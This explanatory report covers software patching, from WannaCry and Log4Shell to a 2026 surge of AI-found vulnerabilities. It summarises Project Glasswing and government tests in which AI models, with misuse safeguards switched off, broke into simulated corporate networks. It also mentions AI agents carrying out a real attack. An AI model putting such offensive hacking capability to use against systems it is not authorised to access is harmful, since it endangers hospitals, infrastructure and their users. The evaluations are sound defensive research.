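A firewall that filtered internet traffic would have protected NHS organisations from infection even if they had not patched, according to the National Audit Office. The worm probably entered through file-sharing connections left open to the internet, although investigators at first suspected email, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Hospitals can block these connections with little disruption, because hardly any need strangers to reach their shared files.

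Filtering is harder inside the organisation, where staff need the same connections for their work. WannaCry also spread through N3, a network that connected all NHS sites, so an infection could come from another trusted NHS site. A firewall at the boundary does little against malware like NotPetya, which arrived in a software update that companies had agreed to accept.

Isolating old machines from the rest of the network protects them against both routes. Hospitals could have done this with their XP scanners. One American agency told GAO that it protects components that can't receive updates by keeping the system off both its own network and the internet. This works best for a system that rarely exchanges data, but even then somebody eventually brings in a file or a maintenance laptop. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached isolated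 computers on a USB stick.

Isolating systems can also cause some of the disruption that an attack would. During WannaCry, 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection, more than the number that reported being infected, though a few of the 46 had infected devices they hadn't reported. Some had switched off email or disconnected from N3 because nobody had told them what to do, and others couldn't reach records held by a trust that had shut down. Radiologists with a disconnected MRI scanner could still scan patients, but they couldn't send the images to doctors elsewhere in the hospital. Disconnection probably prevented some infections, though nobody knows how many.

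An organisation can disconnect quickly if other people can wait for its service. After a break-in in November 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline and gave banks more time to file their reports (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). An emergency department can't disconnect as quickly because it can't delay treatment in the same way.

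Speed is a further problem for any defence that people have to switch on. NHS trusts began reporting trouble late in the morning of 12 May, but officials didn't settle who would lead the response until 6:45 that evening. In September 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. According to an analysis that Coker reports, defenders detected it within 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain it. Network barriers that are already in place don't depend on anyone noticing an attack in time.

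The same is true of allow-listing, which lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. It suits a pump controller better than an office laptop, because the controller does the same few jobs for years. Simonovich recommends allow-listing, firewalls and divided networks for unsupported equipment, but says only that they can "somewhat" reduce the risk and gives no figures for how many attacks they stop. An attacker may still be able to misuse an approved program, or log in with a stolen password as NotPetya did.

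If these defences fail, people may still be able to keep a service running by hand. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 continued to treat emergency patients throughout the weekend, two of them with outside help. Staff used pen and paper to give out medicines and keep records, which they later had to type into the computers. The timing helped, because the attack came on a Friday and most family doctors were closed until Monday. Planned care suffered much more than emergency care, since paper can't replace equipment such as a blood analyser, though it can replace an appointment list for a while.

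Manual control has worked in the power industry too. When attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours by operating the switches by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the company had people who knew how to use them. A newer, more automated grid may have neither unless its owner deliberately keeps them.

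Fallback plans also need practice. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack in 2017 but had never tested it locally. During the attack, trusts reported the problem to various bodies, including the police. With email down, staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. By 2024, some parts of the NHS were getting practice from real failures. Computer outages, of which there were 123 that year, often sent staff back to paper, and one NHS technology executive told the government's reviewers that response plans were "so regularly tested because we've had so many incidents."

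## Log4Shell, 2021: a flaw inside other software

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events such as logins and errors. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, nicknamed Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on a vulnerable machine with very little effort. That made it more dangerous than Heartbleed, which only let attackers read memory. Vulnerable copies were also much harder to find, because developers had built Log4j into thousands of other programs, and many people who ran those programs didn't know they contained it.

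Besides writing down text, Log4j looked for special references in it and replaced them with information such as the version of Java in use. In July 2013 an outside contributor asked for a reference that could fetch data from other computers, and supplied the code. The volunteers who maintain Log4j at the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, reviewed and accepted it. Programs often log text that strangers have typed, such as a user name, so a stranger who typed the right kind of reference could make Log4j fetch and run a harmful program.

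The fullest official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the Board to investigate major cyber incidents, and this was its first. The Board concluded that a reviewer who understood the new feature's security risks could have caught the mistake in 2013, but the volunteers had nobody to do such a review.

Veracode, a firm that tests software for flaws, estimated in *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2023) that 88% of organisations used Log4j. Apache doesn't track who uses its software, so nobody had a list of customers to warn.

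### A leak before the patch was ready

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw to Apache |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers start work on a fix in public |
| 1–2 December | Two companies see the earliest known uses of the flaw |
| 5–6 December | The fix enters the public code, and Apache marks a test version |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts about the flaw on WeChat, and scanning begins |
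| 10 December | Apache releases the patch, version 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | Apache announces a second flaw, which version 2.16.0 fixes |
| 18 December | Apache announces a third, which version 2.17.0 fixes |
| 28 December | Apache announces a fourth, which version 2.17.1 fixes |

Apache thought an embargo was impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. Its developers also write their code in public, so anyone could read the fix days before the release. The Cyber Safety Review Board suspected that the firm that posted on WeChat, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. The board suggested that public projects may need to warn users as soon as a fix appears in the code. In 2021 the warning came about five days after the fix, more than twice as long as AI needed to exploit each public fix in the 2026 Firefox tests.

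Accounts differ on whether attackers knew about the flaw before the leak. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) lists as exploits the activity that Cloudflare saw on 1 December and Cisco saw on 2 December. But the company that reported the earliest activity to the Board thought it looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration. The Board found no other use of the flaw before 9 December, even in classified records.

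The Chinese government may have punished Alibaba for reporting the flaw to Apache first. A Chinese regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Alibaba told the ministry 19 days after it told Apache, and news media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with it as a result. The Chinese government did not answer the Board's question about this. The Board feared that punishment would deter others from telling maintainers about flaws, and that early reports to the ministry would let the government exploit flaws before anyone could patch them.

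Owners who patched promptly had to patch again, because the first patch was incomplete and researchers, now examining Log4j closely, kept finding more flaws. Apache issued four versions in 18 days. The later flaws were less serious, but after each announcement owners had to check whether the version they had just installed was good enough.

Hiesgen and colleagues measured the rush to find vulnerable machines by monitoring four blocks of internet addresses, one in the United States and three in Europe. The blocks hosted no services, so nobody had an ordinary reason to contact them. The first Log4Shell scan reached the American block at 11 pm UTC on 9 December, from a source the researchers classed as malicious. The first scan in Europe came 16 hours later, from a security company. Scanning peaked in mid-December, when the American block received more than 40,000 probes a day, most of them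 from one address in Russia. By January, scanning had fallen to 2,000 probes a day or fewer on the American block and about 100 in Europe. Malicious scanning continued after the first weeks, when the known harmless scanners stopped appearing.

Published figures for the number of attempted attacks are hard to compare because each company sees only its own part of the internet. Cloudflare reported 400 attempts per second five days after disclosure, while *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) cites estimates of more than 100 per minute at the peak. Many of the attempts came from researchers, and none of these figures measures successful break-ins.

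### Waiting for two suppliers

Suppose a hospital's scheduling program includes a reporting tool from another company, and that tool contains Log4j. When Apache releases its patch, the hospital has to wait while the tool's maker puts the new Log4j into the tool, tests it and releases it. The scheduling program's maker then has to put the new tool into its program, test that and release it before the hospital can begin its own testing. If each supplier takes two weeks and the hospital takes three, the repair takes seven weeks, and the hospital controls only the last three.

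The delays add up because each supplier waits for the one before. If five suppliers each took two weeks, the hospital could not start for ten weeks. Each further fix from Apache has to go through the whole chain again, so if B's maker had shipped version 2.15.0 on 13 December, the maker would have had to start over the next day.

Google (2021) measured these chains in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. On 16 December it counted 35,863 affected packages, or over 8% of the store, but this included packages that used only a related component, which turned out not to have the flaw. The corrected count was just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. That is twice the average share affected by a published flaw in the store, and more than 40 times the median.

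Only about 7,000 of the packages in the first count used the component directly. In more than 80% of the packages it was more than one level down the chain; in most it was five levels down, and in some it was nine. Google did not recalculate the depths after correcting the total, so they are only a rough guide to the packages that really had the flaw.

Repairs are slowed further by a Java convention: a package usually specifies one exact version of each component it needs, and keeps using that version until a developer changes it. JavaScript packages often accept a range of versions, so they can pick up a fix, or a new fault, the next time someone builds the program. If two parts of a Java program require different versions of Log4j, the build uses the version requested nearer the top of the chain. A's developers could therefore request the fixed version themselves without waiting for B,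 provided they knew B contained Log4j and checked that B still worked.

Within a week, 4,620 packages, or 13% of the first count, had a fixed version. By 19 December, 25% of the corrected count had one. The two percentages cover different sets of packages, so the rise between them doesn't measure the speed of repair. Users also still had to install the fixed versions. Google thought full repair would probably take years, because fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever received a fix.

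Maintained projects did better. In 2023 Apache told Cybersecurity Dive that its own projects and most other active open-source projects had long since upgraded. That leaves abandoned packages and finished products whose makers or owners haven't updated them. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (2024) cites earlier studies in which developers often blamed slow updates on too few staff and the effort of moving to a new version.

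### What the Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, thought much of the response had gone well. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning on 10 December, set up shared chat channels with technology companies, and later ordered civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. It also worked with outside researchers and vendors on a public catalogue of vulnerable products, which owners needed because they couldn't tell what their software contained.

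Many defenders first heard about the flaw on Twitter and were soon overwhelmed by advice of uneven quality. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff ready to act, but few could respond that well. Israel's cyber agency said it closed the flaw relatively quickly because it had assigned people specifically to critical infrastructure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data, and the Board heard anecdotes that the threat prompted many repairs. Auditors had put similar pressure on companies before 2000.

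Owners who couldn't upgrade right away used temporary protections, such as deleting the faulty part of Log4j, filtering incoming traffic or taking machines off the network. Some stopped their servers from making outgoing connections, which blocks the usual attack because the server has to fetch the attacker's program from another machine. This works even if the owner doesn't know which product contains Log4j.

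One federal department spent 33,000 staff hours, the equivalent of about 16 people working full time for a year, protecting its own networks. This delayed other work, including repairs of other flaws. A department can absorb this once, but ten such flaws in a year would require about 165 full-time staff if each took as much work. AI could do part of this work, especially searching for affected programs, but people would still have to agree on outages and deal with suppliers.

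The Board knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure by July 2022, and found that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts predicted. But it stressed that the evidence was weak, because no organisation collected reliable figures, reporting break-ins was mostly voluntary, and many victims never recorded which flaw an attacker had used. One security company had investigated several ransomware attacks that used Log4Shell in early 2022. IBM describes a US alert about Iranian attackers who entered an organisation through an unpatched VMware server, stole passwords and reached the computer that controlled access to its network. The absence of known major attacks on critical infrastructure in the first seven months therefore doesn't mean that Log4Shell did little harm.

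The Board didn't explain why there were fewer attacks than expected. One plausible reason is that products log different text in different ways, so attackers had to adapt the exploit to each product to reach more than the easiest targets. AI agents can now do much of the work of adapting exploits.

The Board also forecast that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". The forecast looks sound halfway through that decade. Log4Shell was still among the ten most targeted flaws of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Cisco Talos, the research group that compiled the ranking, notes that Log4j is often embedded in other software.

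Two attacks reported in late 2026 came through such software. In *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов*, Antipov (2026) reports that an attacker used Log4Shell in a product called Graylog to run commands on at least two servers linked to Ukraine's state data exchange. One held a database of 6.8 million documents, though investigators found no sign of mass copying. The attacker relied mostly on public exploits and had failed to write a new one for a router, so an old flaw can be useful to someone with limited skill. In the other attack, according to The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026), the attackers reached the server that marks a Russian software developer's programs as genuine. They could have used it to pass off harmful software as the firm's own, but nobody has confirmed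 that they did.

### How much of Log4Shell is left?

Researchers could track how many servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed by sending them a simple test. Log4Shell is harder to detect from outside because a server's response depends on what each product logs, so the best-known figures are not counts of vulnerable servers.

Veracode scanned 38,278 applications that contained Log4j, at 3,866 organisations, and reported in 2023 that 38% of the applications used vulnerable versions. Only 2.8%, or about 1,070, had Log4Shell itself. Another 3.8% had version 2.17.0, which fixes Log4Shell but has the flaw announced on 28 December, which an attacker can use only after gaining the right to change the program's logging settings. The other 32% used Log4j 1.2, which lost support in 2015. It lacks the Log4Shell flaw but has at least seven other serious ones, and moving to version 2 can mean rewriting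 code.

The 38% figure is therefore a fair measure of neglected Log4j software, but it overstates exposure to Log4Shell more than tenfold. The 2.8% figure may be too low for software in general, since organisations that pay for scans are probably more careful than most. It also counts a program on one laptop the same as one on 10,000 servers.

*Unnecessary Risk* (2025), by the software company Sonatype, reports that about 13% of the nearly 300 million Log4j downloads from Maven Central in 2025 still contained the Log4Shell flaw. In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports the same overall share, about 13%, for 2024. IBM's *With 40% of Log4j downloads still vulnerable* covers the months after disclosure. Woollacott reports a share of nearly 12% for 2026 and 10.3% in the latest count (2.49 million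 of 24.3 million downloads).

| Period | Downloads with Log4Shell | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At disclosure | Over 99% | Woollacott |
| The following months | 40% | IBM |
| 2024 | 13% | SiliconANGLE |
| 2025 | 13% | Sonatype |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |

The share of downloads that were vulnerable fell steeply and then almost stopped falling, as the number of servers with Heartbleed did. But downloads don't show how many systems run the vulnerable version, because many companies use automated tools that rebuild their programs from scratch and download every component each time. Suppose a thousand projects each download the fixed version once a month, while one neglected project downloads the old version 100 times a day. Over a year the neglected project makes 36,500 downloads and the others make 12,000, so about three-quarters of the downloads are vulnerable although only one project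 in 1,001 is.

Download counts can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A machine set up in 2020 and left unchanged since, as legacy systems and industrial equipment often are, makes no downloads. Nobody can convert the 12% into the share of systems still exposed, or even tell whether that share is higher or lower.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than 619 million downloads of unsupported Log4j versions in 2025, about twice the company's total for all versions. The two counts presumably cover different sets of packages. Sonatype and Veracode both sell tools for finding vulnerable components, so they have a commercial reason to present the problem as large.

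Download shares are more useful for comparing one flaw with another. The makers of JDOM2, another Java component, fixed a flaw in the same month Log4Shell became public. According to Sonatype, 58% of JDOM2 downloads in 2025 were still of the vulnerable version, compared with 13% for Log4j. The JDOM2 flaw is milder, since it lets attackers crash a program but not control it, and few people have heard of it. Publicity and urgency seem to have led many more people to download fixed versions of Log4j, but when flaws arrive by the hundred, they can't all get that much publicity.

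### What component lists would have sped up

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. With such lists, an owner could search all its products for Log4j in minutes instead of asking every supplier. Log4Shell became the standard argument for these lists. The US government's requirement for them comes from an executive order of May 2021, seven months before the flaw became public, although Sonatype credits the requirement to Log4Shell.

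The lists helped little in the emergency. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used them, and none reported having found Log4j that way. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, so software couldn't process them reliably. The Board recommended better tools and asked the government to consider a minimum standard of openness for its suppliers.

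Even perfect lists would have shortened only some steps. In the earlier example, the hospital might take ten days to discover that program A contains Log4j. With a list, it would know on the first day and could block outgoing connections or disconnect the program ten days sooner. The repair would still take seven weeks, because the two suppliers would need just as long. A list would help A's maker more, since the maker could see that B contains Log4j and use Java's shortcut to put in the fixed version directly. If that took the maker no longer than its usual two weeks, the repair would take five weeks instead of seven.

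Veracode's research found that developers fixed half of the flaws in outside components within 89 days overall, but needed more than seven months when they didn't understand how a component related to their program. A shortage of staff or time had a larger effect and could make the work take nearly 14 times as long. These comparisons don't prove that better information or more staff would speed up repairs by the same amount, but they suggest that lists of components won't help much if nobody has time to act on them.

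Component lists can also be wrong about what is running. Sonatype warns that they increasingly describe what scanning tools can see, which may differ from the software in use. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) examines the limits of scanners in finding Java4Shell, a different flaw that is in Java itself. Even when a list is accurate, a program can contain a faulty component without using the faulty part in a way that attackers can reach. After someone reported another Log4j flaw in 2026, Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* stressed the gap between what is technically possible and the practical risk. An owner who treats every match as an emergency could spend thousands of staff hours on programs that were never in danger.

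## AI-found flaws in 2026: discovery against repair

One US federal department spent 33,000 staff hours on Log4Shell, a single flaw. In 2026 AI models began finding thousands of serious flaws in much of the software everybody depends on, and the people who repair it couldn't speed up nearly as much.

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from general release and gave early access to organisations whose software many others rely on, so that they could make repairs before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and three network and security companies. Like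 the private warnings about Heartbleed, early access favoured large, well-connected organisations, but this time they included the makers of the main operating systems.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

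Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded what it showed in May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
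| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports waiting for a patch tripled between the two dates, even though the share patched doubled, because there were more than six new reports for every new patch.

The real gap between discovery and repair is probably somewhat smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, or decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing. The newest reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow for a fix. But about 1,450 reports had no recorded reply. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

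Anthropic said then that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only finished patches, which would make it far too low, because maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Checking the findings is slow too. By November Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. They confirmed 94% as real, although that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may never fix. The rate may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious.

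Outsiders could verify little of this at first. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company does publish a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can later check that a published report matches what Anthropic recorded earlier. But Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update the ledger from 22 May until about the end of August. The fingerprints also don't show how serious an unpublished flaw is.

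### How well the models can attack

Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more clearly at writing exploits for flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

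The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its AI models, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools he had already used. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main practical advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves reviewers' time.

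A whole attack is a harder test because it combines many steps. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with weak defences. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

By December the institute had a much harder network, called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building with a security company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had no passwords for the network, and their goal was to take control of the part that held research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, give the results for the three OpenAI models:

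| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, and the security patches on its machines dated from before September.

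Some of these conditions also occur in real organisations. The models attacked in November, so the patches were at least two months old, and many organisations are further behind than that. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A good response team might well have stopped the models, but it would have had to act within hours. In the September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, defenders began responding 19 hours after detecting it, and the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been over by then.

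The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. So the newest models can't break into everything, but defenders can't rely on tests of earlier models to judge what new ones can do.

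Safeguards on the commercial models limit who can use these skills, but they don't apply to downloadable models that people run on their own machines. In 2025 downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI later measured a smaller gap. If the gap stays below ten months, anybody could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the autumn of 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

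### What 100,000 published flaws mean

On 13 November the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, also gives another tracker's slightly lower count of 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 in all of 2025. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had predicted 66,000 for the year, but the total passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). On either count, the average from then until mid-November must have been more than 400 CVEs a day, compared with about 130 a day in 2025.

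Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in reported flaws to people searching with AI. Glasswing directly accounts for little of it. By 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, though Glasswing partners may have published other findings under their own names. Limiting access to one model therefore does little to limit how many flaws people find.

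System owners have had more repairs to make as the number of flaws found has grown. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. They also describe signs that the rush to patch contributed to outages at several large organisations in November.

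But 100,000 CVEs give attackers far fewer than 100,000 usable attacks. A flaw may only crash a program, require a password the attacker doesn't have, or affect a product with few users. AI also makes it easy to report minor flaws that people wouldn't have bothered to report before. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has been stable.

If attackers exploit a stable 1.4% of published flaws, the number they exploit still rises with the total, from about 670 of the 2025 flaws to about 1,400 of those published by mid-November 2026. The US government's list of exploited flaws, which is shorter because its rules for inclusion are stricter, has grown more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 for 2025, a rise of 45%. Both figures lag behind events, since attackers may first use a flaw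 long after its publication and victims may take months to notice.

The CVE count also leaves out much that attackers can use, including insecure settings, stolen passwords and flaws in an organisation's in-house software. It omits most of Glasswing's unpatched findings too. Anthropic's dashboard shows 5,087 reported flaws but only 230 CVE numbers.

### A backlog of 1,800 fixes

Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using, which is too slow to keep up with the attacks. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, calculated an average time to exploit of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. Qualys' more recent average of minus seven days comes from different records, so it doesn't continue the series exactly, but attackers are clearly exploiting flaws sooner.

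Prompt patching still prevents many attacks even when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative, but it needs other protection alongside it. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, yet an owner who patches within two weeks is safe from the second attack. The average also covers only flaws that attackers used.

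The number of patches now adds to the delay. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 patches a month and can install 700. The backlog grows by 300 a month and reaches 1,800 after six months. If staff install patches in the order they arrive, a new one then waits about 2.6 months (1,800 ÷ 700), or 11 weeks. After a year the wait is over five months, even though staff still install 700 patches a month.

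This organisation would have to install fixes 43% faster to stop the backlog from growing. To also clear the backlog of 1,800 fixes over the following six months, it would have to install 1,300 a month, nearly twice its present rate. Hiring 1,000 contractors is one way to do this, but few hospitals or water companies can afford it.

The order in which an organisation installs fixes matters much more than the total number. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers will eventually use 14 of each month's 1,000 flaws. After six months, an organisation that installs fixes in order of arrival has 1,800 waiting, about 25 of them for flaws that attackers will use. If it instead immediately fixes the 100 most dangerous-looking flaws each month, and these include 90% of the ones attackers will use, it still has 1,800 fixes waiting, but only about three are for flaws that attackers will use.

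| Order of work | Fixes waiting after six months | Waiting fixes for flaws that attackers will use |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1,800 | 25 |
| The 100 most dangerous each month first | 1,800 | 3 |

Catching 90% is an optimistic assumption. The usual severity scores would not be enough, because they describe how bad a flaw could be in general. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected machine, and how its failure would affect the business. An organisation that waits for proof of exploitation will be too late to stop the first attacks. It will also struggle to judge how exposed its machines are if it can't list them.

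AI could also undermine this method, which works because attackers have ignored most flaws. They did so partly because writing an exploit took scarce expertise. If they came to use 10% of flaws instead of 1.4%, a month's 1,000 fixes would include 100 for flaws that attackers use, and an owner who chose perfectly would still fill the whole priority list with them. Severity is already a less reliable guide. In reports that Epoch AI reviewed, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. An owner might have ranked each of those flaws near the bottom of the list.

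### Will the flaws run out?

If software contains a limited number of flaws, finding them faster should eventually leave fewer for attackers. Researchers disagreed about this long before AI could search for them.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no clear evidence in public records that years of finding and fixing flaws had made software better. He also pointed out that if a program has so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a defender, fixing that flaw prevents few attacks, while announcing it lets attackers target everyone who hasn't patched.

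Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which tracked flaws in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, as would be expected if fewer remained. But progress was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least another 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers also took unusual care over security, so it may have improved faster than ordinary software.

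AI weakens Rescorla's objection because people with similar tools are more likely to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives a hint of this. It reports that three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates of other findings by Claude. Searches by one company overlap more than searches by rivals would, but if Claude keeps finding the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model would probably find many of them too. Each repair would then do more good than Rescorla assumed.

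If a better search tool were depleting a program's hidden flaws, discoveries would jump and then fall. Suppose a program has 200 hidden flaws, developers add 20 a month with new code, and searchers find 10% of the total each month. That is also 20, so the total stays at 200. A new AI tool then lets searchers find 50% each month. Discoveries jump to 100 in the first month, fall to 60, 40 and 30 in the next three, and eventually level off near 20. By then, about 40 hidden flaws remain before each month's search, a fifth of the original number.

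Linux may be near that peak. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project patched more than a thousand flaws in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in October alone. On 9 November The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, saw signs that AI-prompted patches had peaked. The modest result for curl, which other AI tools had already searched, fits this pattern.

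This is encouraging, but both projects have expert maintainers and receive far more attention than most software. Discoveries could also drop because searchers have moved on or reviewers are exhausted. A better model can find flaws that its predecessor couldn't, which would cause another surge of discoveries, and developers who use AI to write more code may add new flaws faster. Even if the newest version of a program has no flaws left to find, older copies will still have them. A hospital scanner that nobody updates doesn't benefit from fixes to the Linux kernel, and attackers can use the published patches to locate its flaws.

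### AI on the repair side

Businesses used Claude Security, a tool that searches code and proposes repairs, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. That is over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate the disclosure. This suggests that having staff with authority over the code matters at least as much as having an AI model.

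The number of patches doesn't measure their quality. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested AI-written patches and found that few fully succeeded. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but if even 5% of patches were faulty, an organisation that received 1,000 a month would have to deal with 50 bad ones. Reviewers could, at little expense, have a second model attack each patch before release, though both models might miss the same mistake.

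Another approach is to remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many old programs are written in languages such as C, which let a program read or write outside the memory it should be using, as happened with Heartbleed. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. About two-thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for such memory errors.

Google has shown that changing languages works even without rewriting all the old code. In 2024 it reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the flaws in Android, its phone system, to 24% in about five years, after its developers started writing most new code in safer languages. AI could make it practical to convert old code as well. However, a rewritten program must still do everything that other programs depend on, and a safer language doesn't prevent errors in logic. One of the most serious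 flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The library did not check website certificates properly, which let an attacker forge them, and a programmer could make the same mistake in a safer language such as Rust.

Mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes that testing would miss, because it covers every input within its stated limits rather than a sample. Proofs have required a lot of labour, though. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI could do much of that work, and a separate program can check the finished proof, so nobody would have to trust the model's reasoning.

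A proof guarantees only the property proved. Proving that a library never makes a memory error does not rule out other kinds of mistake or prevent an administrator from choosing a weak password. But a proved component would protect every program that includes it, provided that the proof covers how the program uses it.

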